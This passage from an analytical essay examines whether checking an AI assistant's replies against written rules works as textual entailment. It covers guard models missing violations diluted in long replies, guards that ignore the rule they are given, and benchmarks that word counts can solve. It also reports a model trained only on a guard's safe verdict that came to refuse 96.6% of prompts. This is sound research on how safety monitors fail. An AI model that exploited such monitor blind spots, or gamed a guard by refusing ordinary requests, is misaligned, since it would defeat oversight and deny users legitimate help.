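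Trees don't resolve conflicts between rules either. Suppose another rule requires the assistant to give complete first-aid instructions in an emergency, and a user asks how much adrenaline to give a friend who is having a severe allergic reaction. If the adrenaline is a prescription medicine, the assistant has to break one of the rules. Each tree gives the correct verdict on its own rule, but neither determines which rule should take priority. The company can add an emergency exception to the dose rule if somebody notices the conflict, but a policy with 33 rules, the average at SafePyramid's top level, has 528 pairs of rules to check.

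Benchmarks can be written to avoid this work. SafePyramid's exception rules name the rule they waive, and Cisneros-Velarde wrote policies that don't overlap. Contracts are less orderly, and *COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,700 test cases from 633 of them by linking clauses that define each other's terms, make exceptions to each other, or conflict. Five small language models scored between 34.5% and 56.8%, and training on similar cases raised their scores to between 73.9% and 78.9%. A legal expert who checked 50 of the labels rejected four. Most of the wrong labels involved ambiguous wording or conflicting requirements, so these problems also affect the people and models that write the tests.

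Finally, the tree itself can be wrong. Suppose the company changes the exception to "unless the operator has said that the user is a clinician or a carer and the user has asked for a dose". This could mean that both clinicians and carers have to ask, or that only carers do. The two readings produce formulas that give different results whenever the assistant volunteers a dose to a clinician. Even careful authors can disagree about a tree. In Saeidi and colleagues' study, a third author reviewed 50 of the trees and rejected four.

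A wrong tree repeats its mistake on every reply of the same kind, which is worse than an occasional misreading. But the mistake is easier to find, because the company can list the verdict for every combination of answers for the rule's author to check. Malik and colleagues describe two such repairs. In one, the question was whether somebody had to mark information as confidential "at the time of disclosure", a time limit the rule didn't contain, so they changed only the question. In the other, the answers were right but the formula was too broad, so they changed only the formula.

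In a third case, the questions and the formula were right, but the company's lawyers decided after reading the whole contract that the clause needed no action. They left the rule unchanged and recorded an exception for that contract. An assistant that tells a user to take 10 mg instead of the 100 mg they were about to take would need similar treatment. D is true, C is false and the tree correctly returns a violation, but somebody has to decide whether the company should act on it.

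## Partial violations and long responses

A company deciding how to act on a violation usually wants to know how bad it is. An assistant breaks the dose rule whether it tells a user to take 10 mg of lisinopril or 1,000 mg, but the second reply is far more dangerous. An entailment test gives both the same label. This is a problem for premise 5, that a three-way label is the verdict the company wants.

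### Three kinds of partial violation

People call a violation "partial" for at least three reasons.

A reply may break the rule in only part of its text. Suppose the assistant writes forty sentences about blood pressure, covering salt, exercise and home monitors, and one of them is "Take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day." That sentence breaks the rule completely, and the only difficulty is finding it.

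A reply may break the rule *to a limited degree*. The reply "Somewhere between 10 and 40 mg a day should suit you" recommends a range instead of a dose, so the user still has to choose. The whole reply is a mild violation, and no part of it is worse than the rest.

A reply may also meet only some of several requirements. Suppose a reply about a prescription medicine must name the common side effects, warn the user not to stop taking it suddenly, and refer them to a pharmacist. The hypothesis "The assistant left out at least one of these" is true whether the assistant does only the first two or leaves out all three.

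### Confidence and seriousness

An entailment probability measures how likely it is, according to the model, that a reply breaks a rule, not how severe the violation is. A score of 0.6 for "The assistant recommended a dose of a prescription medicine" means the model gives a 60% chance that the reply recommends one. "Doctors usually start people like you on 20 milligrams" might get 0.6 because it only hints at a recommendation. "Take 10 mg of lisinopril" and "Take 1,000 mg of lisinopril" should both score close to 1 because both are obviously recommendations, even though the second dose is far more dangerous.

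Confidence and seriousness should both affect what the company does, but as separate quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a reply breaks the rule, *L* the harm done by letting a violation through, and *C* the cost of blocking a compliant reply. Blocking is the better choice if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a violation would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should block any reply with a probability above 0.2. If it would do only a quarter as much harm, the company should wait for 0.8. A probability of 0.6 therefore justifies blocking a possible serious violation but not a possible mild one. (This assumes that *p* is accurate, which an NLI model's scores often aren't.)

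Guards with an adjustable threshold can blur this distinction. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard whose first output word is "safe" or "unsafe". The guard flags a text if the probability of "unsafe" reaches a threshold that the administrator sets, for example 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Wang and Li present this as a way to match a company's tolerance for risk. Lowering the threshold makes the guard flag less probable violations. But a company can't raise the threshold to ignore only trivial violations, because the guard may assign a high probability to a trivial violation and a low one to a grave violation. A separate threshold for each rule would help if some rules matter more than others, but not if violations of the same rule differ in seriousness.

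### One bad sentence among forty

A checker can score a long reply as a whole or one sentence at a time.

Scoring the whole reply can hide a violation in one sentence. Suppose a model gives the lisinopril sentence a 0.95 probability of violating the rule and each of the other 39 sentences a probability of 0.01. The average is 0.03, which is below any sensible threshold. A model that processes the whole reply at once doesn't take an average, but a single sentence can lose its influence in a similar way.

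Taking the highest score instead of the average gives 0.95, so the checker catches the violation. But the model then has forty chances to make a mistake on a compliant forty-sentence reply. If it wrongly flags 2% of compliant sentences, and its errors are independent, it gets all forty right with a probability of 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, so it wrongly flags about 55% of these replies.

| Sentences in a compliant reply | Flagged, with 2% errors per sentence | Flagged, with 0.1% errors per sentence |
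|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 55.4% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 9.5% |

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 forty-sentence replies break the rule and the checker catches all of them. It also flags about 549 of the 990 compliant replies, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. To flag only 5% of compliant replies, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.13% per sentence.

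The least compute-intensive way to reduce false alarms this far is probably a second check, in which a larger model rereads each flagged sentence with the surrounding conversation. The larger model would have to judge only about one compliant sentence in fifty. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of those false alarms, the combined error rate would be 0.1% per sentence, and the company would block about 4% of compliant forty-sentence replies.

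In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A reply about medicines contains far more sentences that the checker could wrongly flag than a reply about football does. The overall share of flagged replies would then be lower than 55%, but users who ask about medicines would get most of the false alarms.

Splitting also removes context. If the assistant writes, "Ignore websites that say this: 'Feeling dizzy? Take 20 mg of lisinopril.' It could hurt you", the quoted instruction looks like a violation when checked alone. Splitting can also hide a violation, as in "Lisinopril suits most people with your readings. Start with 10 mg." The first sentence contains no dose and the second doesn't name the medicine, so a checker might pass both. Checking overlapping groups of two or three sentences would catch this violation, but not one in which the name and the dose are a page apart.

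### Evidence from checking summaries

Researchers who check summaries for factual errors have studied this choice in detail. They take the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and look for anything in the summary that the document doesn't support.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a three-sentence summary in which one sentence has no support in the document. An NLI model given the full document and summary still assigned entailment a probability of 0.91. The SummaC method instead pairs every document sentence with every summary sentence and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence stood out. The simpler version of SummaC then averages the scores, which gives 0.67 and partly hides the problem again. A rule checker shouldn't average, because a single violation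 breaks the rule.

The length of the premise matters most for rule checking, because the response is the premise and the hypothesis is usually one sentence. Laban and colleagues varied the size of the premise while testing one summary sentence at a time. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the simpler version of SummaC, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Size of premise | Model trained on MultiNLI (%) | Model trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC (%) |
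|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraph | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Two sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| One sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |

When trained on MultiNLI alone, the model did little better than guessing on whole documents, but much better on pairs of sentences. VitaminC is a dataset of claims, each paired with one Wikipedia sentence that supports it and another that doesn't. After training on both datasets, the model was slightly more accurate on whole documents than on sentence pairs. So the difficulty with long premises came at least partly from the training data, and splitting is not always worthwhile. Splitting is also slow, as SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 6,200 for a model that scored each document whole.

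Those documents were news articles. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) found in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* that better training data did not solve the problem for longer texts. Their model had also trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC. On short news articles, using the whole document gave an AUROC of 0.73, the same as their own method. On scientific papers, it gave 0.63, compared with 0.71 for their method. The whole-document method tended to score even supported sentences close to zero. In a rule checker, the equivalent error would be a missed violation.

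The InFusE method chooses a different premise for each hypothesis. It ranks the document's sentences by how related they seem to the hypothesis, then adds them to the premise one at a time until the neutral probability stops falling. Its average AUROC across seven summarising tasks was 0.66, compared with 0.63 for a method that selects a fixed number of sentences and 0.59 for whole documents. A rule checker could use the same procedure to connect a medicine named on the first page with a dose on the second, and could show a reviewer the sentences it used. But the scores are still low, and a violation is not the same as an unsupported claim, so a company would have to test the method on its own rules.

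### Guards on long texts

Guards built on language models also miss violations in long texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short passages with known labels in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations. The guards caught 76% of harmful passages in texts of 256 words, but only 25% in texts of 32,768 words. When the researchers filled the long texts with copies of the harmful passage instead, detection fell only from 85% to 68% as length increased, so dilution by harmless text caused most of the loss. The guards' attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input, also shifted from the harmful passage to the surrounding text.

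Few chat replies approach 32,000 words. At about 1,000 words, Qwen3Guard's strict setting caught 85% of harmful passages, down from 88% at 256 words. LlamaGuard 3's detection rate fell from 66% to 38% over the same range. A company can therefore find a guard that works on ordinary replies, but it should test the guard at the lengths its assistant produces. It should also vary the position of the violation, because guards detected harmful content best at the start of a response.

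*LongGuard* also tests splitting. When the guards checked a text in pieces and flagged it if any piece looked harmful, false alarms rose from 14% with one piece to 75% with 512 pieces. The 2% error rate in the earlier calculation would have made a false alarm practically certain with 512 pieces, so the guards must have made far fewer errors on most of the pieces. But other guards had already removed anything they found suspicious from the Wikipedia text, so ordinary text would probably cause more false alarms. Choosing the size of the pieces according to the length of the text gave a better balance, raising the average F1 score from 65 to 82, but false alarms still rose from 17% to 29%.

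General language models have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), LLaMA-3 had to pick out the harmful sentences in a text. As the researchers added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones, the model missed more of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences it picked were harmless.

### Attempts to grade entailment

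Finding the sentence that breaks a rule doesn't show how serious the violation is. Researchers have tried several ways of treating entailment as a matter of degree, and each would give a rule checker different information.

*Partial textual entailment* measures how much of the hypothesis the text supports. In *Recognizing Partial Textual Entailment*, Levy, Zesch and colleagues (2013) wanted to capture cases in which a text "almost" entails a hypothesis. They tested each facet of the hypothesis separately, where a facet is a pair of words and the relation between them. The idea came from marking students' answers, where a student who explains two points out of three deserves some credit. Nielsen and Ward (2007) set out to label such fine-grained relationships in almost 16,000 pairs of answers, and their early analysis found substantial agreement between annotators.

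Rules with several requirements are much like exam questions. A partial entailment test could show that the assistant named the side effects and gave the warning but didn't mention a pharmacist. For a prohibition, however, partial entailment is misleading. For example, the reply "Take 200 mg of ibuprofen" supports nearly every facet of the hypothesis "The assistant recommended a dose of a prescription medicine", because the assistant recommended a dose of a medicine. Only "prescription" is unsupported. The assistant has complied with the rule even though the hypothesis is almost entailed.

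*Probability labels* measure how likely a hypothesis is, given a premise. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to rate premise-hypothesis pairs from SNLI with a slider. One premise is that a man is singing into a microphone. SNLI labels both "A man performs a song" and "A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium" as neutral, but the workers gave them 95% and 0.6%. After training on SNLI's labels and the workers' ratings, BERT's estimates correlated at 0.68 with the workers' averages on the development set, while new ratings from people reached 0.70. BERT still made some gross errors, such as giving a race car sitting in the pits a 72% chance of going fast.

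These labels would let a checker distinguish the replies that now share the neutral label. The reply about eating less salt would score close to zero and a veiled recommendation much higher, so reviewers could start with the most likely violations. But "Take 10 mg" and "Take 1,000 mg" would still both score near 100%. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) also disputes that one continuous scale can replace the three labels, and gives examples in which the probabilities fit poorly with the labels SNLI's annotators gave the same pairs. For a company, a probability of 50% could mean that the operator's instructions are missing or that the assistant's wording is ambiguous, and only ambiguous wording calls for a closer reading of the reply.

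*Distributions of judgments* record how people disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement about a pair was just random error around one true answer. They fitted each pair's ratings with a single bell curve and with a mixture that could use several, then compared how well each predicted ten held-back ratings. For most pairs, the single curve did as well as the mixture. For the rest, the mixture usually predicted better, which suggests that the raters had split into groups and that the held-back ratings split the same way.

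Averaging reviewers' judgments hides this kind of split. If half of a company's reviewers are sure that "Somewhere between 10 and 40 mg a day should suit you" recommends a dose, and the other half are sure that it doesn't, the average is 50%, the same as if every reviewer were unsure. Only a split shows that the company needs to decide whether the rule covers ranges.

### Systems that score violations

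Some developers score the violation directly instead of modifying entailment. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, a method published in 2024 for training safer models, uses a list of true-or-false propositions about a response, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities becomes part of the reward for the model being trained.

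A company could apply this to the dose rule by giving "recommends a dose" a weight of −5 and "recommends more than the maximum dose" a further −10. The weights represent seriousness, which an entailment score does not measure. But the sum mixes seriousness with confidence again. A 60% chance of recommending a dose contributes −3, and so would a certain but milder violation with a weight of −3. That is reasonable in training, where the average over many responses matters, but less useful to a reviewer, who might handle a doubtful case and a mild one differently.

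Scored rubrics work in a similar way. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each one positive or negative points. A language model then checks which criteria a response meets. This suits rules with several requirements, because the score rises with each one the assistant meets, but it suits prohibitions less well, because good features can cancel out a violation. If recommending a dose loses the assistant five points, it could earn them back by being polite, clear, brief, accurate and sympathetic. A company that uses a rubric should therefore keep its strict prohibitions out of the score and check them separately.

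A yes-or-no verdict also has limits as a training signal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small language model with a reward of 1 if a guard model classified its output as safe and 0 otherwise. The model's refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and a different guard model still classified 98.1% of the responses as safe. But this improvement came from rewarding helpfulness, not from grading violations by seriousness.

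The Qwen3Guard report calls the guard's three labels severity levels, but it defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or be disputed across applications. The way the developers created the label fits this definition better than the term "severity level". They trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient by changing the proportion of safe examples, and labelled a text "controversial" if the two kinds gave conflicting verdicts. A grave violation that the lenient models missed would therefore be labelled "controversial", even though a mild one that both kinds recognised would be labelled "unsafe".

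The "controversial" label does help a company adapt the guard to its own policy. On ToxicChat, a benchmark with lenient labels, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 80.9 when "controversial" counted as safe and 66.2 when it counted as unsafe. A version trained without the label scored 71.1. On Aegis, which is stricter, the model scored 75.3 when "controversial" counted as safe and 90.9 when it counted as unsafe, and the version without the label scored 86.1. To benefit, a company has to know which setting suits its rules. The largest Qwen3Guard averaged 90.0 on English prompts using the better setting for each benchmark. With either setting throughout, it would have averaged about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

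These benchmarks have yes-or-no labels, so the scores don't show whether people would find the same texts borderline. People often disagree even on simpler questions. In the datasets that Laban and colleagues collected, the available Fleiss' kappa values for human judgments of factual consistency ranged from 0.53 to 0.80, and they cite earlier work that needed eight annotators per summary for high agreement. Agreement was better on the concrete criteria in *SLR-Eval*. This suggests that a company would get more consistent results by asking several specific yes-or-no questions than by asking how bad a reply is on a scale of one to ten.

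### Who decides where the line is

A defender of the reduction can reply that the checker doesn't need to grade violations. Speeding is also a matter of degree, but legislators set a limit, so a camera only has to determine whether a car exceeded it. Likewise, once the company has written down whether a range counts as a dose, a binary check is enough.

Experimenters already have to set such thresholds. Each comment in ETHOS has a rating from 0, for no hate speech, to 1, for clear hate speech. Goldzycher and Schneider needed yes-or-no answers to compare with their model's, so they rounded the ratings at 0.5. A company might reasonably prefer a threshold of 0.3 or 0.8, and no amount of entailment data could settle the choice.

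The reply works well for the dose rule, even if the company wants several levels of seriousness. The company could use three hypotheses: that the assistant recommended a dose or a range of doses, that it recommended a particular dose, and that it recommended a particular dose above the maximum. The answers separate harmless responses, ranges, ordinary doses and overdoses. In general, a scale with *k* ordered levels needs *k* − 1 yes-or-no questions, and the company can combine the answers with an expression tree. It still has to decide where a range that extends above the maximum belongs.

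The reply is weaker when a rule has no natural steps. Suppose the company forbids its assistant from being preachy. Reviewers may agree that one response is preachier than another without being able to say when a response becomes too preachy. The company could collect ratings and choose a cut-off, which would make the final check binary. But most of the work would be predicting the rating, and an entailment label doesn't do that.

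A violation can also build up over several replies. Suppose a user keeps asking about lisinopril, and the company has decided to allow dose ranges. The assistant first says that people take between 10 and 40 mg, then that someone with the user's readings would take less than 20 mg, and finally that the lower end is best. Each reply may be permitted on its own, but together they recommend 10 mg. A checker can catch this only if the premise includes the whole conversation, and a longer premise makes any single sentence easier to miss.

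## Whether the checker uses the rule

Most of the argument so far has assumed premise 6, that the checker compares the response with the rule. Researchers have had reason to doubt this since 2018, when they found that NLI models can guess many labels from the hypothesis alone.

### Guessing from one text

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained models on the hypotheses from ten entailment datasets, without the premises. On six of the ten, the models did better than always choosing the most common label. Their accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for the most common label, and about 55% on MultiNLI, compared with about 35%.

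The relative gains were largest on these two datasets, where crowdworkers had written the hypotheses. People asked to write false captions may well reuse the same few words. If 95 of every 100 hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, a model can answer "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears and usually be right without using the premise. Poliak and colleagues call such words "give-aways".

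A model can sometimes legitimately label a hypothesis without using the premise. One dataset includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which anyone who knows some biology can accept. But a model that chooses a label because the hypothesis contains "nobody" is relying on a learned association, not knowledge of the world. Such cues remain a problem, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model to expose them.

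In rule checking, the corresponding shortcut is to guess from the reply alone. Under the violation-hypothesis casting, every reply that a company checks against the dose rule has the same hypothesis, so a model that used only the hypothesis would give every reply the same score, and the company would soon notice. But a model that used only the reply, such as one that flagged anything containing "mg", could appear quite accurate.

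The main attraction of entailment was that a new rule would need only a new sentence. If the verdict doesn't depend on that sentence, the company has a classifier for some general notion of misbehaviour, and rewriting the rule won't change its verdicts. This would hardly matter to a company whose rules never change. A conventional classifier for dose recommendations doesn't receive the rule either, and it can still be accurate.

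### Deleting or replacing the rule

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called *rule blindness*, in which removing or replacing the rule doesn't change a checker's verdict.

Much of their audit concerns an activation probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal state while it processes a text. They averaged the model's vectors for a small set of compliant cases, did the same for violations, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *d* that points from violations towards compliance. A new case with vector *a* gets the score *a · d*, and a higher score means the case looks more compliant.

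The researchers tested the probe on OmniCompliance, a collection of rules and cases from 20 domains, including data protection and health care. The original cases state the outcome, such as a fine of 725,000 euros, so the researchers removed that part. With the correct rule and the case, the probe's AUROC was 0.952. Deleting the rule raised it by 0.003, and so did substituting a rule from another domain. With the rule alone and no case, AUROC fell to 0.563.

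Sadhu and colleagues fitted a new probe for each condition, so the result shows only that a detector can do well on this dataset without the rule. For example, most people would guess that a clinic that posts its patients' records online broke the rule printed beside the case, whatever that rule was. A detector might still use the rule when the verdict depends on it, so a better test would use cases of that kind.

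Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran such a test on three models. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only the broken rules from the list, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general language model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply user-supplied rules, changed its verdict in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should not affect the verdict, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

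Li and colleagues designed their own guard, LPG, to avoid these failures. They drew and shuffled a new list of rules for each training example, and LPG's verdict has to include the number of any rule it finds broken.

Sadhu and colleagues then ran a similar test on LPG. They gave it 200 violations, each with the broken rule and four irrelevant rules from other domains, and it flagged 182. When they deleted the broken rule, LPG changed its verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of the flagged cases. When they instead replaced the rule with a counterpart that permitted what had happened, it did so in 7.1%, so it still flagged about 169 cases that now complied.

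LPG had nevertheless cited the right rule 91% to 95% of the time. The other four rules came from different domains, so matching the topic was enough to find the right one. The results suggest that LPG responds to the topic of a rule far more than to what the rule requires, so a company shouldn't treat a citation as evidence that the guard has applied the rule.

### The crossed test

Even when a test changes the rule and keeps the case the same, a checker can pass without applying the rule to the case. Sadhu and colleagues first built 208 pairs in which the same case appeared with a permissive rule and with a prohibitive one. A probe trained on these pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, reached an AUROC of 0.943. But the case violated the prohibitive rule in every pair, so the probe could succeed by recognising prohibitive rules and ignoring the case.

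Their crossed test closes off both shortcuts by pairing two rules with two cases. A simplified version uses rules about how long a company keeps personal data:

| Rule | Data kept for 30 days | Data kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data for at most 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Keep data for at least 90 days | Violates | Complies |

Each rule and each case appears once with each verdict, so the verdict can't be determined from either one alone. A checker that tossed a coin for each rule-case pair would get all four right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. A checker that ignored the rule would never get all four right, because it would give the 400-day case the same verdict under both rules, and one of those verdicts would be wrong. A score of 0% therefore typically indicates a checker that uses only one of the texts or always gives the same answer, rather than one that guesses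 randomly.

The actual cases are harder. In one group, the rule lets a bank make simplified checks on a dormant retail account holding less than $1,000 and on a dormant institutional account holding less than $5,000. The alternative rule swaps the two limits. The two cases are a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. The checker has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type in the rule, and compare it with the balance. There are 200 such groups across eight domains, and a program calculated all 800 labels.

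| Checker | AUROC | All four verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 0.500 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0.0–0.5 |
| LPG | 0.535 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, answering at once | 0.507 | 0.0 |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard apply fixed categories of harm and never received the rules, so they could not have passed. LPG received the rules and still scored low on this test, despite an AUROC of 0.943 on OmniCompliance. A high score on an ordinary benchmark therefore reveals little about whether a guard uses the rule. Badly chosen thresholds alone don't explain the low scores, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

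Sadhu and colleagues caution that they tested the step-by-step judge on only 40 of the 200 groups, with one prompt and one random seed, and that it used more computation than the version that answered at once. They report a 95% confidence interval of 58.9% to 85.4%. Both the score and the interval fit 29 groups out of 39, so one group seems to have dropped out. They conclude that the test is solvable, but don't claim that written reasoning is necessary or sufficient.

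They also tried three other judges, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only on the earlier 208 pairs. These judges followed the change of rule between 23% and 59% of the time, compared with 86.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge can get those pairs right from the rule alone, so the researchers don't take the gap as evidence that the three are more rule-blind. Because the three weren't tried on the crossed test, the evidence for step-by-step judging there comes from a single small model.

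Another limitation is that the probe results depend heavily on where the probe's vector comes from. It came from the last word of the text, which normally belonged to the case. When the rule was placed last instead, AUROC on OmniCompliance fell from 0.952 to 0.668. The probe may therefore be a poor guide to what the rest of the model has computed.

The crossed test also can't distinguish a checker that ignores the rule from one that uses it but can't do the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B scored no better than guessing when it answered immediately, but it evidently could use the rule when it wrote out the steps. Its problem may have been doing a lookup and a comparison in one pass, which a larger model might manage. LPG is a clearer case of rule blindness. It kept its verdict more than half of the time when the only relevant rule was missing, and detecting a missing rule requires no arithmetic.

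### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

Rule blindness can go unnoticed because many compliance benchmarks don't require a checker to use the rule. Sadhu and colleagues trained simple models on seven of them, using only weighted word counts.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | AUROC from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Verdicts stated in the text | 0.982 |
| AIReg-Bench | Human experts | 0.957 |
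| SafePyramid | Predictable from the rule's text | over 0.90 |
| OmniCompliance | Records of enforcement | 0.896 |
| CompliBench | Verdicts stated in the text, and other data | 0.879 |
| FlexBench | Moderation labels | 0.802 |
| IFEval | A program that checks the response | 0.574 |

The researchers consider the first four unsuitable for testing whether a detector uses rules. The shortcut tends to arise when somebody chooses the label before writing the case, because a writer who knows the case is a violation describes it in suspicious terms. On OmniCompliance, even a direction fitted to positive and negative film reviews scored 0.914. Human labels don't solve the problem, since the style of the documents in AIReg-Bench predicted the experts' verdicts.

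In *SafePyramid*, the benchmark with rules that modify each other, the shortcut is in the rule rather than the conversation. The words of the rule alone gave a score above 0.90, while those of the conversation alone gave exactly 0.500. This is close to what Poliak and colleagues found, since some rules are more likely to be broken than others.

A word-count model needs suitable training data to exploit such cues. On DynaBench, it scored 0.982 when the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the test set, but did little better than chance when they trained it on the benchmark's separate training set. The 0.982 shows that the test set can't establish whether a guard uses the rule, not that a word-count model would make a good guard.

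LPG's results on DynaBench were stranger because it did best without any rules. Its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct rules, 0.687 with rules from an unrelated case, and 0.913 with none. Sadhu and colleagues think the rules took up space in LPG's limited input and pushed out useful parts of the conversation.

### Guards that flag everything or nothing

A guard can also get a respectable-looking score by giving the same verdict every time. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyGuardBench, which contains 59,997 pairs of a rule and a record of what an AI agent did on a website. For example, an agent might buy two cakes when the rule allows one. The agent broke the rule in 42.4% of the pairs, so a guard that always answered "no violation" would be right 57.6% of the time.

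A guard that flagged every pair would therefore have an accuracy of 0.424. It would catch every violation, and 42.4% of its flags would be correct, so its F1 score would be 2 × 0.424 × 1 / (0.424 + 1), or 0.595. Meta's Llama Guard models score almost exactly like guards with a constant verdict:

| Guard | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0.424 | 0.595 |
| Llama Guard | 0.426 | 0.596 |
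| Llama Guard 3 | 0.425 | 0.595 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.424 | 0.595 |
| Flags nothing | 0.576 | 0.000 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.575 | 0.002 |

The two scores and the share of violations determine how often each guard flagged a pair. Llama Guard 1, 3 and 4 must have flagged more than 99% of the pairs, and Llama Guard 2 about 0.1%. Wen and colleagues write that versions 3 and 4 often classified clear violations as safe, but their own results imply that these versions classified fewer than 1% of all pairs as safe.

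Meta built these guards to detect harmful content, and buying a second cake isn't harmful, so the scores don't measure how well the guards detect harmful content. Llama Guard 2 scores 15 points higher than the other three only because most of the pairs comply.

Wen and colleagues also trained their own guard, PolicyGuard-4B, which reached an accuracy of 90.1%. When they left one of the five types of website out of the training data, accuracy averaged 90.8% on that type and 93.3% on the others. They take the small drop as evidence against shortcuts. But the same procedure produced the rules for every type of website, so a shortcut could also work on the omitted type. To balance the data, they also paired agents' records with randomly chosen rules that the agents hadn't broken. Many of those rules would have had little to do with what the agent did, so a model could score well partly by judging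 whether the rule was relevant. Replacing each broken rule with a permissive version would test this directly.

### What to expect of NLI guards

Hardly any of this evidence comes from NLI models. No published crossed test seems to include an NLI guard such as CrossingGuard. Sadhu and colleagues report no crossed-test result for GLiGuard, which scores category names instead of hypotheses. They ran it on some of their other tests, including OmniCompliance, where its AUROC was 0.703.

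There is some reason to expect NLI models to be less rule-blind than other guards. In SNLI, each caption comes with hypotheses written for all three labels, so a model can't do well in training by using the caption alone. It also needs the hypothesis, which states the rule in the violation-hypothesis casting. CrossingGuard's training data likewise has three hypotheses for each prompt. If a guard's training data instead pairs each conversation with only one list of rules, the guard may be able to predict the label from the conversation alone.

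Poliak and colleagues showed that SNLI rewards ignoring the premise. With a fixed hypothesis, ignoring the premise would raise or lower the scores of all replies together, so it would affect the threshold more than the ranking. This may partly explain why Goldzycher and Schneider's accuracy depended so much on the wording of the hypothesis.

This is a prediction, though, and a model can use both texts without relating them properly. It might match "10 mg" in the reply with "10 mg" in the hypothesis and miss the "not". I also expect a small NLI model to fail the bank cases, which need a lookup and a comparison in one pass.

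A company can run a crossed test on its own rules, and the test needn't involve numbers. For the dose rule, it could write one version with an exception for clinicians and another with an exception for carers. It would then pair each version with an operator who has said the user is a clinician and with one who has said the user is a carer. The reply in all four cases is "Take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day", which complies only when the exception matches the operator's statement. With 50 such groups of four cases, random guessing would get all four verdicts right in about three groups, and a checker that ignores the rule would do so in none.

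### Training a guard to use the rule

A small test in *Jev-Guard* (2026) suggests that rule blindness isn't inevitable. The paper tests a guard for AI agents on edited rules without retraining it. The edits changed the correct verdict on 30 actions and left it unchanged on 30 others. One of the guard's outputs, a choice between "compliant" and "violation", was right both before and after the edit for 21 of the 30 actions whose verdict changed and for all 30 of the others. A rule-blind guard would have scored zero on the actions whose verdict changed. A separate safety output got all 30 of those right but only 24 of the others, because it kept flagging six cases in which an agent had lawfully stored data for 14 days.

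An obvious remedy is to train on changed rules, which gives a guard's data the property that SNLI already has. Feng, Ding and colleagues tried this in *AdaGuard* (not the AdaGuard whose grading rubric came up earlier). Some of their training examples keep an agent's actions but change a permission, threshold or exception in the rules. Others keep the rules and change what the agent did. The guard also writes a short analysis before its verdict.

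Their 4-billion-parameter model judged 89.3% of their own test cases correctly, compared with 67.3% for a DynaGuard model of the same size. On DynaBench it scored 71.8%, below DynaGuard's 74.2%. Neither result shows whether the guard would pass a crossed test, because their own test cases came from the same procedure and DynaBench has known shortcuts. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the changed rules from that of the written analysis.

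### Whether reasoning rescues the reduction

Step-by-step reasoning supports the claim that rule compliance and textual entailment are the same relation. Textual entailment depends on what a typical reader would infer, and the definition doesn't require the reader to answer instantly. A careful person can work out from the bank's rule and the description of the account whether the bank complied, and the judge's score of 74.4% suggests that a fairly small model often can too. One-pass guards fail because they don't recognise the relation, so their failures don't show that it is absent.

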